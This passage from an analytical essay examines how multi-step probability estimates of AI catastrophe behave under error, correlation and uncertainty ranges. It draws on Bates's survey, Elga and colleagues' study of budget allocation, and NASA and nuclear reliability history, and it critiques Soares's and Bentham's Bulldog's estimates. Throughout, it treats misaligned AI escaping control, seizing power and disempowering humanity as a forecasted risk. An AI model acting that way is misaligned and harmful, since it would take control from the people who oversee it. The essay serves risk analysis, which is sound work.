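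Overestimating a risk also has a limited effect on the estimate of success. If the true risk of takeover were a hundredth of the forecaster's 20%, the probability of success would rise by only 13 points. If the true risk were 60%, three times the forecast, the probability of success would fall by 26 points, to 26.2%.

### Errors in the same direction

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

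ln S = ln s₁ + ln s₂ + … + ln sₙ

In the running example, the five terms add up to −0.65, and takeover accounts for about a third of that. An error in any chance of avoidance raises or lowers the sum, so errors in the same direction accumulate, while independent errors partly cancel.

Suppose the estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe through each pathway is off by about 5% of its value. With five pathways, the total would be off by about 23% if the errors all point the same way, but typically by only about 11% if they are independent. With twenty pathways, overestimating every chance by 5% would nearly triple the estimated chance of success, while independent errors would typically shift it by about 22%, because their combined effect grows roughly with the square root of the number of pathways. A long list is therefore fairly safe to use when the estimator's mistakes are random, but risky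 when the estimator is consistently too pessimistic or optimistic.

Small changes to every risk can affect the estimate as much as a large error in one. In the running example, raising every risk by 5 points cuts the probability of success from 52.3% to 39.0%, almost the same result as doubling the risk of takeover alone. Raising every risk by 10 points cuts it to 28.6%. Lowering every risk by 5 points, which reduces the risk of gradual loss of influence to zero, raises the probability of success to 69.0%.

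Analysts often present sensitivity in a bar chart called a tornado diagram. They move one input at a time from the low end of its range to the high end, hold the others fixed, and draw a bar for the resulting change in the answer, with the longest bar at the top. For the table above, the longest bar would be takeover's, from 39% to 59%. The chart alone doesn't show that success could fall outside that range, as it does in the last row of the table, which runs from 24% to 73%.

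A chart with one bar per pathway misses the effect of causes that several pathways share. For example, a forecaster who has overrated governments has probably underrated several of the risks. The earlier model gave success rates of 88.5% in competent worlds and 28.6% in incompetent ones, and assumed the two were equally likely. If the chance of a competent world is 25%, the overall chance of success is 44%, and if it is 75%, success rises to 74%. That range is wider than any single pathway's bar. Giving the shared cause its own bar, and letting the pathways' risks change with it, would include this effect in the chart.

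The ranking also depends on the ranges the analyst chooses. Suppose the forecaster is confident that the risk of takeover is between 18% and 22%, but thinks the risk of gradual loss of influence could be anywhere from 1% to 25%. Takeover's bar then covers less than three points, while the bar for gradual loss of influence covers thirteen. Gradual loss of influence is now the pathway most worth researching, even though it looked the least dangerous.

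### A new pathway or a better number

Adding an independent pathway with risk q multiplies S by 1 − q. Raising an existing risk by d points has the same effect when q = d ÷ sᵢ. In the running example, adding a pathway with a 10% risk lowers success to 47.1%, and so does raising the risk of takeover from 20% to 28%.

Adding five new pathways with a 1% risk each would lower the estimated chance of success to 49.8%, and raising the risk of takeover from 20% to 24% would lower it to 49.7%. A group that found five remote dangers might therefore have learned as much by determining whether 20% or 24% was right, if it could. If the estimate already includes a remainder for unlisted dangers, the five discoveries should lower it by less.

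Adding a new pathway to catastrophe can only lower the estimate of success, but revising the probability of an existing pathway can raise or lower it. Anyone who adds pathways should therefore revisit the existing ones too.

### How to use ranges

Suppose each risk has an optimistic and a pessimistic value. Multiplying all the optimistic values together, then all the pessimistic ones, gives a range for the combined estimate. This method turned a 5% to 25% chance for each survival story into a chance of destruction between about 32% and 81%. The range is reasonable if one underlying mistake would affect every input, but otherwise it exaggerates the uncertainty. For example, if each of five risks independently has a 10% chance of being worse than its pessimistic value, the chance that all five are worse is one in 100,000.

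A better method is to draw the inputs at random from their ranges many times, as SaferAI does in its cyberattack models. If the inputs share a cause, the draws have to be correlated.

When the uncertainties are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so a forecaster who wants only the chance of success can use the mean of each range and ignore its width. This does not work when the uncertainties are shared. Suppose each risk in the running example is either 5 points higher or 5 points lower than stated, with even odds.

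| How the five uncertainties are related | Mean chance of success | Typical distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 52.3% | 7 points |
| All higher or all lower together | 54.0% | 15 points |

Sharing the uncertainty moves the mean by less than two points but doubles the spread.

The mean of a range often differs from its middle figure. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at about one in ten. He warned that each of his estimates in the book could easily be a factor of three higher or lower. If 3.3%, 10% and 30% are equally likely, the mean is 14.4%, and that is the figure to use when multiplying probabilities.

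The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions whether a factor of three is wide enough. Its author thinks that even after years of work, people may still be unsure of the order of magnitude. The post points out that some of the estimates are too high for the true risk to be a hundred times greater, though it could be far lower. For the chance of success, an overestimate is less worrying than an underestimate. If the risk from AI were close to zero instead of 10%, the chance of avoiding all the dangers would rise by about a ninth, whereas if the risk were 30%, that chance would fall by more than a fifth.

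### A survey that seemed to dissolve the risk

The most ambitious attempt to apply ranges to AI risk, Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, came from a 2022 contest. The Future Fund, a philanthropy, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. It put the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, if AGI arrives, at 15%, and said a figure below 3% would change its plans substantially. Bates argued for 1.6%.

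Bates's data came from 42 people who answered a survey advertised on AI risk forums. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. Respondents gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises, all conditional on somebody inventing AGI. The averages in the table are geometric means of the odds. Bates converted each probability to odds, multiplied the n answers, took the nth root, and converted the result back to a probability.

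| Step, given the earlier ones | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
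| Its power grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| The same probability when asked for directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

On a logarithmic scale, the fifth step, whether people could stop an AI that was already gaining power, accounts for about 62% of the gap between the two products, and the third step accounts for most of the rest. Bates, however, attributes almost all of the gap to the fifth step.

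He then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no signs of alien civilisations. For each step he picked one person's answer at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while about one in twenty gave 50% or more. Many results were low because one low answer makes the whole product small, however high the others are. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a final step at 100% would not raise it. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. His 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds over all the runs.

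Several readers objected to that average. One gave the example of a fair coin that decides which of two other coins you toss, one that lands heads 99% of the time and another that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is about 10%. Bates replied that he had averaged odds, not probabilities, which does give 50% in this example. The reader answered with a less symmetrical case, in which the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The true chance is 25%, so a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, which would mean turning the bet down.

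Bates said the geometric mean of odds was a sound default for pooling forecasts, partly because it treats 99.99% as a much stronger claim than 99%. He added that he preferred it only weakly and that the shape of the distribution mattered more than any summary of it.

The readers were right about the headline. If a twentieth of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean risk, which is more than 1.6%. The ordinary mean of the runs was about 9.6%. This could have been calculated without the simulation, because with independent draws, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. The fall from 18.7% to 9.6% therefore comes from averaging the answers to each step differently, not from any hidden effect of uncertainty.

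Another reader objected to mixing different people's answers. If Aida gives every step 10% and Bjorn gives every step 99%, Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should say 47%. Drawing each step at random from the two of them gives an average of only 2.6%, because most runs combine some of Aida's answers with some of Bjorn's, which neither of them believes. Bates considered this the strongest argument against his method. When he kept each person's answers together, the ordinary mean rose to about 17.3%, and the geometric mean of the odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. He didn't think an error of that size was fatal when people were unsure of the order of magnitude. But 17.3% is slightly above the Future Fund's own 15%, so on this reading his survey gives the fund no reason to lower its estimate.

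For the third step in his list, the respondents gave a 37.5% chance that somebody would deliberately set the AGI a catastrophic task. Those futures lower the risk of an AI escaping control, which is what the fund asked about, so a "low-risk world" in Bates's sense can be one where catastrophic misuse is very likely.

These objections don't undermine his more general point. He compared the problem to buying a house in an area where one electrician did dangerous work. The average house might have a 10% chance of fire each year, but any given house has either a 50% chance or a 1% chance, so it makes sense to find out who wired it. If the danger from AI depends on a fact that researchers could discover soon, discovering it may be more useful than refining the average.

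That works only if the spread reflects such a fact. One reader noted that a 10% risk can be described as even odds of a 1% or 19% risk, or as a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. We can't tell from a survey which of these descriptions, if any, matches something real. A spread among 42 volunteers' estimates may reflect only disagreement between them.

The lopsidedness also depends on which outcome requires all the steps. Another commenter multiplied six numbers chosen at random between 10% and 90%, and the average result was about 1.6%. With these numbers, most worlds look safe if catastrophe requires all six steps, but doomed if humanity must get six things right to survive.

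### Dividing a budget between risks

Sensitivity matters to people who fund risk reduction as well as to forecasters. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out how to divide a fixed budget between several independent risks, then tested whether people do it well.

Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, which gives it a 1.6% chance of surviving both. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The first project improves the chance of surviving both by more, multiplying it by 2.25 to reach 3.6%, while the second doubles it to 3.2%. This holds even though the second project adds 40 percentage points to the chance it targets, eight times the 5 points that the first adds.

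In their model, spending vᵢ on risk i raises the chance of surviving it from sᵢ to sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ measures how well the risk responds to money. The aim is to maximise the product of these chances. The best plan spends first on the risk with the lowest ratio sᵢ ÷ aᵢ, which they call the complacency appropriate to a risk. Spending raises that risk's ratio. When it reaches the next lowest, the plan splits further money between the two risks to keep their ratios level, and so on until the budget runs out.

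Suppose three risks have survival chances of 20%, 30% and 60%, and spending the whole $100 million on any one of them would raise its survival chance by 20 percentage points. The first $50 million goes to the first risk and raises its survival chance to 30%. The remaining $50 million is split equally between the first two risks, which both reach 35%, and the third gets nothing. Overall survival rises from 3.6% to 7.35%, compared with 6.5% if each risk had received a third of the money.

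Elga and colleagues asked American adults recruited online to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk. In each of six problems, participants divided $100 million among three risks. Of the 1,199 people recruited for the first experiment, 783 finished it and passed an attention check. These participants spread the money more evenly than they should have. They correctly gave more to risks that responded well to spending, but they took far too little account of how low the chance of survival was. When the researchers fitted a simple rule to the choices, the weight on survival was about a quarter of what the best allocations required, and the weight on responsiveness was about four-fifths.

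In a second experiment, 797 participants saw the same problems described in terms of avoiding disasters, and another 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival, so they didn't have to calculate the ratio themselves. Neither change improved the allocations. The extra figure seems to have confused people, since 59% of that group failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others. The study had 2,072 participants across the three groups.

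The participants were members of the public, so the results may not hold for officials or grant-makers. The model also assumes that each dollar does as much good as the last, which Elga and colleagues call unrealistic in most cases. They recommend showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, so they don't have to compare projects one by one. The same approach seems sensible for forecasts. Someone choosing between two research questions could compare the chance of success under each possible answer.

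When Elga summarised the paper on the EA Forum, a commenter named Vasco pointed out that the illustrated problem began with survival chances of 2%, 9% and 43%, or less than one in a thousand overall. He thinks the real near-term risk of extinction is very low. If every risk is at most 10%, the gains from reducing them nearly add up, and a funder can pick the project that removes the most risk per dollar. Elga agreed that the interaction between the risks is then modest. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth 10% more than the same improvement to the second. At 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more.

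In the running example, a point off the risk of takeover is worth 19% more than a point off the risk of gradual loss of influence, and a modest difference in the cost of reducing each risk could outweigh that. For someone who thinks humanity has a 10% chance of solving one problem and a 50% chance of solving another, adding a point to the first chance is worth five times as much as adding a point to the second. So the bias that Elga and colleagues found matters most for pessimists.

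### The effect of removing one risk

Elga notes that Ord had made the same point about combining risks in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. It is easiest to see by removing a risk completely. If the risks are independent, removing risk i raises success from S to S ÷ sᵢ, a gain of

S × pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ)

The value of removing a risk is therefore proportional to its odds, pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ), not its probability. Suppose there are two risks, of 10% and 90%, which leave a 9% chance of success. Removing the smaller risk raises the chance of success to 10%, and removing the larger raises it to 90%. The larger risk is nine times as probable, but removing it adds 81 times as much to the chance of success.

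For small risks the odds and the probability are nearly equal. *A critique of The Precipice* compares a one-in-six risk of extinction from rogue AI with a one-in-100,000 risk from an asteroid. Removing the AI risk is about 17,000 times as valuable as removing the asteroid risk if value is measured by probability, and 20,000 times as valuable if it is measured by odds. That difference gives little reason to change plans.

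According to the critique, Ord put far more effort into estimating the sizes of the risks than into estimating how easily people could reduce them. He recommends that when the risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should spend on each in proportion to its share of the total risk. That would be the best division if each doubling of the money spent on a small risk removed the same fraction of its original size. If returns are constant, as Elga and colleagues assume, this division would usually be wrong, because nearly all the money should go to one or two risks. How quickly returns diminish can therefore matter more than the probabilities.

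When there are many risks, removing one raises the chance of success only slightly. With twenty independent risks of 10% each, eliminating one raises it from 12.2% to 13.5%, while halving all twenty would raise it to 36%. Pessimists who believe there are many risks therefore have a strong reason to look for shared causes they could improve.

All these gains assume independence. Ord expects most pairs of risks to be positively correlated, and suggests starting from independence and checking how much the conclusion changes under the extreme alternatives. In the running example, removing takeover raises success by 13 points if the pathways are independent. If the smaller dangers arise only in worlds that takeover would ruin anyway, and overlap with each other as much as possible, the gain is only 5 points, from 80% to 85%, because seizure of power would still ruin 15% of futures. If no two pathways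 arise in the same future, the gain is the full 20 points, from 40% to 60%.

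## How such calculations have fared in engineering

Engineers combine the failure probabilities of many parts to estimate how likely a rocket or reactor is to fail, and they can sometimes check the estimate against a record of years of operation. There is no comparable record of past attempts against which to check an estimate of AI catastrophe.

### Apollo

The most famous example is General Electric's estimate for the Moon landings. According to Haggai Cohen, NASA's deputy chief engineer during the Apollo programme, NASA hired the company to calculate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely, and the answer was "less than 5 percent" (IEEE Spectrum, *The Challenger Disaster*, 1989). Cohen said the head of NASA feared that the number would do irreparable harm if it became public, so he ended the work. Will Willoughby, who ran reliability and safety for Apollo, said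 NASA then chose to build confidence through careful design instead of statistics.

The evidence for this story is weak. Cohen was recalling events from about two decades earlier. *Program Promotion Can Distort Space Systems Engineering and Deny Risk* (Jones, 2019) repeats the 5% figure, but its source is the Spectrum article. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for NASA Managers and Practitioners* (Stamatelatos, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2002) calls the story a legend and gives the probability of success only as "very low". None of these accounts gives the calculation's inputs, so we can't tell from them which inputs were wrong.

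Jones also quotes a member of the team that first planned Apollo. That team calculated that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely, even if every part of the mission worked at least as well as anything before it. With three astronauts to a crew, ten crews would be lost for each one that returned, so a crew would have about a 9% chance of coming home.

A better-documented calculation appears in NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965). NASA wanted a 90% chance of a successful landing mission and set a target for each major part of the vehicle. The last row of the table gives the product of these targets.

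| Part | Target in NASA's specification | Target after checking the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 95% | 90.7% |
| Second stage | 95% | 91.6% |
| Third stage | 95% | 94.1% |
| Instrument unit | 99% | 99.2% |
| Command and service module | 96% | 96.4% |
| Lunar module | 98% | 98.7% |
| All six | 80% | 74% |

NASA gives the last figure as 73%. Even the targets in its specification multiply to only 80%, so the mission would have missed the 90% goal even if every part had met its target. Such a product is sensitive to small changes in its inputs. The 95% figure for the first stage assumed that each of its five engines was 99.9% reliable. The engine contracts specified less, apparently about 99% each, which lowered the figure for the whole stage by more than four percentage points.

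These figures are targets, not forecasts, but they use the product rule, and NASA noticed one way it could be too pessimistic. The spacecraft's electronic systems could partly substitute for one another, yet their combined target was close to the figure for a design in which every system had to work.

Plain multiplication would have badly underestimated the crew's chance of survival, because a failed mission need not kill anyone. NASA divided the flight into 27 phases and considered how the crew could get home from each. For much of the journey, for example, the lunar module's descent engine could back up the main one. The crew's estimated chance of survival was 96%, well short of the 99.9% goal. By that estimate, everyone would still have returned from about six in seven failed missions.

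The 1965 report also complicates Cohen's account. Stamatelatos and colleagues date the discouraging calculation to early in the Apollo project, but in mid-1965 NASA was still multiplying reliabilities and planned to publish predictions for the landing mission in its next report. If that date is right, NASA did not stop making such calculations immediately.

### What seven missions can show

NASA planned ten Moon landings and cancelled the last three. It flew the other seven missions, and six of them landed. *Managing the Moon Program* dates the first landing to July 1969 and the last to December 1972. Apollo 13 turned back after an oxygen tank exploded, but all seven crews came home.

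If each mission had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least six successes in seven would have been about one in ten million. It would have been about 40% with a 73% chance per mission, and 85% with a 90% chance. The record therefore rules out 5% for the spacecraft that flew, but it hardly distinguishes between 73% and 90%.

The 5% estimate may still have been right for the design that General Electric studied. If a mission needs a hundred independent things to work and each is 97% reliable, the mission succeeds about 5% of the time. Raising that to 86% would require each to be 99.85% reliable, which means cutting its failure rate by a factor of about twenty. Some of that difference could come from component figures that were too pessimistic to begin with, and some from repairs. In 1965, engineers preparing a short test flight of a smaller Saturn rocket reported problems they had found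 on the ground, including a failed weld in a hydrogen tank, a split tube in an engine and a structural beam that broke under load.

Jones thinks awareness of the danger caused much of the improvement, because it made people at every level obsessive about reliability. If he is right, a gloomy forecast can help prevent the failures it predicts. One programme is not enough evidence to establish this, and luck may also have played a part.

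The record of seven missions also leaves out Apollo's worst accident, a 1967 fire that killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The capsule was filled with pure oxygen. Jones reports that Joseph Shea, the programme manager, had dismissed the possibility of a fire a few months earlier, although fires in pure oxygen had already killed people elsewhere. Even a perfect calculation of the risk in flight would not have included these deaths, because they happened on the ground.

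Apollo 13 illustrates a different weakness, the assumption that failures are independent. Jones explains in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that a test at too high a voltage had fused an oxygen tank's thermostat switches shut. The tank later overheated and damaged its wiring, which eventually short-circuited and started a fire. The resulting explosion also damaged the second oxygen tank, so anyone who had treated the two tanks as independent would have underestimated the chance of losing both. The crew survived by sheltering in the lunar module.

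### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers made the opposite mistake with the Space Shuttle. After *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

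NASA managers may not have agreed on a single figure. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, Bryan O'Connor, then NASA's director of Shuttle operations, says the estimate before *Challenger* was 1 in 10,000.

According to IEEE Spectrum, the government required several of the estimates because a Shuttle was going to launch Galileo, a spacecraft that carried plutonium.

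| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Company, 1979–82 | Loss of the Shuttle during launch | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A committee's judgement about the boosters |
| Teledyne, 1983 | The solid-fuel boosters | About 1 in 100 | The record of earlier rockets |
| NASA's Johnson Space Center, 1985 | A fracture in a booster's case or joints | 1 in 100,000 | A table that turned the word "remote" into a number |
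| Planning Research Corporation, 1988 | Loss between launch and release of the payload | 1 in 78 | A new risk assessment |

The Wiggins team had found that other solid-fuel rockets failed catastrophically between once in 59 launches and once in 34. The committee overseeing the work decided that newer boosters would be more reliable and assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each, then added a second option of 1 in 10,000. The Shuttle had two boosters, so if the failure of either would destroy it, a rate of 1 in 1,000 for each means about 1 in 500 for the pair, which is already worse than the study's figure for the whole vehicle. The main error was replacing a measured rate with a hoped-for one, and a more elaborate fault tree would not have corrected it.

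The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. That is one loss in about 68 flights.

| Assumed risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of at least two losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |

Two losses are enough to reject the managers' figure but not to measure the risk precisely. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record is compatible with any constant risk between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 19. The 1988 estimate had the benefit of hindsight, because it was made after the *Challenger* accident. Its real test was the roughly 107 flights that followed, for which it implied 1.4 losses and NASA suffered one. Teledyne's estimate is more impressive because it came before *Challenger*, although it covered only the boosters, which caused one of the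 two losses in 135 flights. The other Shuttle, *Columbia*, was lost because insulating foam had damaged its heat shield.

The risk was probably not constant. *Shuttle Risk Progression* reconstructs it at key flights from the first one onwards, using NASA's later risk model and what engineers had learned in 30 years of flying. The aim was to show how reliability grew, so that planners of future spacecraft would understand the danger of a first flight. A falling risk could easily produce the same record. For example, if the risk was 1 in 30 on each of the first 35 flights and 1 in 150 on each of the other 100, the expected number of losses would be 1.8. The average of 1 in 68 would then be less than half the risk the first crews faced.

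*Challenger* also shows how a backup can fail together with the part it protects. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the boosters, and in the joint that failed, hot gas burned through both. The joint opened wider than its designers had intended, and earlier damage to the rings had been worse at low temperatures. If each ring fails on an average of 1% of flights and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 flights. But if one flight in 50 takes off in severe cold, when each ring has a 40% chance of failing, both fail about once in 310 flights with the same 1% average. The beta-factor model represents this kind of shared cause.

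NASA had flown with damaged O-rings before the Challenger accident. Jones describes the sociologist Diane Vaughan's finding that managers came to regard the damage as normal because each Shuttle returned safely. Those flights counted as successes, but the damage was evidence that the design did not work as intended. NASA had also decided early not to use reliability numbers in designing the Shuttle, so it had not collected much of the data that would have supported them. One safety official said that 28 flights had not produced 28 times as much data as one flight, because engineers largely stopped taking measurements once they had certified a component.

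### Nuclear power

While NASA avoided such calculations, the nuclear industry adopted them. Stamatelatos and colleagues say it did so almost as a last resort, to defend its existence. The engineer Norman Rasmussen led the landmark Reactor Safety Study of 1975 for the US government. His team used event trees and fault trees to estimate how often a reactor core would melt and how much harm would follow.

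Three years later a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, because it found errors in both directions that were hard to weigh against each other. The group also thought the stated ranges of uncertainty were far too narrow. Errors that partly cancel can leave the central estimate reasonable, but that doesn't justify a narrow range, because nobody knows in advance how well they will cancel.

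The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island supported one of the study's lessons, that small leaks and human mistakes could matter more than the large pipe break that designers had concentrated on. A valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Stamatelatos and colleagues write more generally that combinations of common, nearly harmless events are often more dangerous than a single rare disaster.

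In other accidents, a single event caused several failures. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, a worker using a candle to check for air leaks set fire to cables that served several safety systems. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami disabled the backup power of several reactors, and three cores melted. Counting the three meltdowns as independent failures would exaggerate how often reactors fail on their own, while leaving floods out of the model would make the backup generators look much safer than they were.

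### Which errors carry over to AI

Invented component figures are a bigger problem for AI than they were for NASA. The Wiggins team had a record of solid-fuel rockets that the committee could have relied on, but a forecaster who assigns 2% or 10% to a pathway to AI catastrophe has no measured rate to use instead.

The problem of omitted pathways applies fully to AI estimates. In several of these disasters, somebody already knew about the danger. People had died in oxygen fires before Apollo 1, and NASA knew about the damage to the O-rings and to the Shuttle's heat shield. The remainder in an AI estimate, which accounts for pathways not listed separately, should therefore cover dangers that people know about and have dismissed, as well as those that nobody has imagined. Asking the people closest to the work may uncover some of these dangers, since the Shuttle's engineers were much closer to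 the truth than their managers.

Estimates of AI risk can also go wrong by treating safeguards as independent when they share a weakness, as the two O-rings did, or by overlooking that one safeguard can substitute for another, as some of Apollo's electronic systems could.

The role of repairs is the hardest lesson from engineering to apply to AI. Apollo's engineers could break a tank on a test stand and weld the next one better, and NASA redesigned the boosters after *Challenger*. AI developers can also find and fix faults in testing, which is a good reason not to apply today's failure rates to every future system. But nobody can make repairs after an extinction or a permanent loss of control, so the analogy with engineering depends on dangerous faults causing smaller accidents first. Carlsmith expects such warnings, while Soares largely doesn't.

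NASA would have needed about 300,000 Shuttle flights without a loss, all with the same design and in similar conditions, to be 95% confident that the risk of loss per flight was below 1 in 100,000. Relevant trials are even scarcer for AI. Developers can run a model millions of times, but those runs provide little evidence about a more capable successor, or about situations in which the model has enough power to do irreversible harm.

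## Checking a finished estimate

A published estimate is often a single percentage with a list of reasons for it. A reader can find most of the errors described so far by asking seven questions in order.

1. Does the author say what counts as failure, and by when?
2. Is each listed condition really required, or each listed pathway really enough by itself?
3. Are variants of the same thing merged into one item?
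4. Is each probability conditional on the items before it?
5. Does the calculation allow for causes that affect several items at once?
6. Is there a remainder for unlisted routes, both to failure and to success?
7. Does the author give a range, and say which input moves the answer most?

The order matters because nobody can tell which conditions are required until the outcome is defined, and refining an item's probability is wasted work if the item should be counted as part of another.

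Two published arguments make good test cases because they reach opposite conclusions. Soares put the chance of ruin above 90%, and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog put it at 2.6%.

### Soares's requirements, item by item

Soares's outcome is "ruin" from misaligned AI and his period is "our lifetimes", and both are loose. The period would end decades later for a newborn than for a sixty-year-old. The commenter titotal also complained that Soares treats the alignment problem and existential risk as the same thing, although AI systems might do things people don't want without killing everyone.

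The table groups his fifteen requirements into five broader conditions. Two of the comments are by the LessWrong contributor who estimated the danger from a series of AGI projects.

| What must go right | Broader condition | Is it required, and what does it overlap with? |
|---|---|---|
| Some way of deploying early AGI would prevent disaster | Plan | The contributor thinks this over 95% likely if the other items hold |
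| A leading organisation knows of it and accepts it | Plan | Required only if survival depends on deploying AGI |
| That organisation has enough time | Time | Either a long lead or cautious rivals would do |
| No authority wrecks the effort | Governments | A government that slowed every developer could also supply time |
| Alignment researchers are central to development | Research | The contributor thinks this has basically happened |
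| They notice every lethal problem early | Research | Close to required, since a missed problem is lethal by definition |
| They work productively | Research | Largely the same hurdle as noticing the problems |
| Their work adds up, or needs few steps in sequence | Time | Soares accepts plenty of time as a substitute |
| Much of the work comes before AGI exists | Time | Soares accepts a delay in deployment as a substitute |
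| The first teams care about alignment in the right way | Developers | A cheap, simple solution would demand less of them |
| Their managers can tell real solutions from fake ones | Developers | Required unless the first solution they try happens to work |
| Staff detect warning signs | Developers | Overlaps with noticing lethal problems |
| The team doesn't split | Time | Matters mainly because a split creates rivals |
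| The technology doesn't leak | Time | Matters for the same reason |
| The insights behind the lead stay secret | Time | Soares lists it because a larger lead buys time |

Six of the fifteen items are mostly about time. The contributor agrees that many of the others are far from certain and partly uncorrelated, though he gives them better odds than Soares does. He objects that the few very likely items make the list look more daunting than it is.

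The earlier illustration gave each requirement an 86% chance and treated them all as independent, which left about a 10% chance of success. If the contributor is right about his two items, so that one has a 95% chance and the other is certain, the chance of success rises only to 13%. Merging items makes a bigger difference, though its size depends on how far the items in each group describe the same hurdle.

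| Broader condition | Number of items | If the items are independent | If they overlap completely | A middle figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 2 | 82% | 86% | 84% |
| Time | 6 | 40% | 86% | 65% |
| Research | 3 | 74% | 86% | 80% |
| Developers | 3 | 64% | 86% | 75% |
| Governments | 1 | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| All five | 15 | 13% | 47% | 28% |

The middle figures are guesses, and the one for time matters most because it has the widest range.

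The next correction is for competence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is competent. In a competent world, each of the five conditions fails a fifth as often as its average, and otherwise each fails 1.8 times as often as its average. The chance of success is then 80% in a competent world and 7% otherwise, or 43% overall.

Humanity might survive without meeting all five conditions, for example through a lasting ban or because an escaped AI proves too weak to win. If there is a 10% chance of surviving when at least one condition isn't met, the overall chance of success rises to 49%.

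An 86% chance of success on nearly every item can produce an overall chance of success anywhere from 10% to about 50%. Soares knew that the items overlap and are correlated, and he didn't multiply the chances, so this doesn't refute his figure. But it does show that the length of his list contributes very little to it.

The overall chance of survival is at least the chance of surviving by an unlisted route, so that chance must be under 10% for ruin to be "over 90%". Titotal's missing premise matters here because if a misaligned AGI had a 20% chance of failing to defeat humanity, ruin could not exceed 80%. If all the unlisted routes together have a 3% chance instead, ruin exceeds 90% when the five broader conditions are independent and each has less than a 59% chance. It also exceeds 90% if incompetent worlds are certain to fail, competent worlds succeed 80% of the time as before, and the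 chance that the world is competent is below about 9%.

The last version is closest to Soares's own account. He still has some hope because he may be wrong about humanity's competence, the whole model may be badly off, or people may just manage to do everything on the list. Disputes over his figure should focus on whether humanity quickly becomes much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else, because he names that as the variable that could overturn his argument.

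### Five stages to a low estimate

Bentham's Bulldog gave his estimate in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligent AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He listed five things that could prevent this and gave each a probability, assuming the ones before it had failed.

| What might prevent ruin | Chance that it does | Chance of ruin still left |
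|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| After a near miss, people shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

He originally gave the last item 30%, but lowered it after learning that an AI model could probably run on a personal computer. He calls the 2.6% risk insane and wants more people to work on alignment.

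He defines his outcome more clearly than Soares does, but his headline figure covers only misaligned AI. He separately gives about an 8% chance that AI will lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way, such as through misuse. The two add up to a little over 10%, four times the headline figure. They also cover different periods. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, asked him about the headline figure and learned that it extends into "the very distant future", while the 8% is for the near future.

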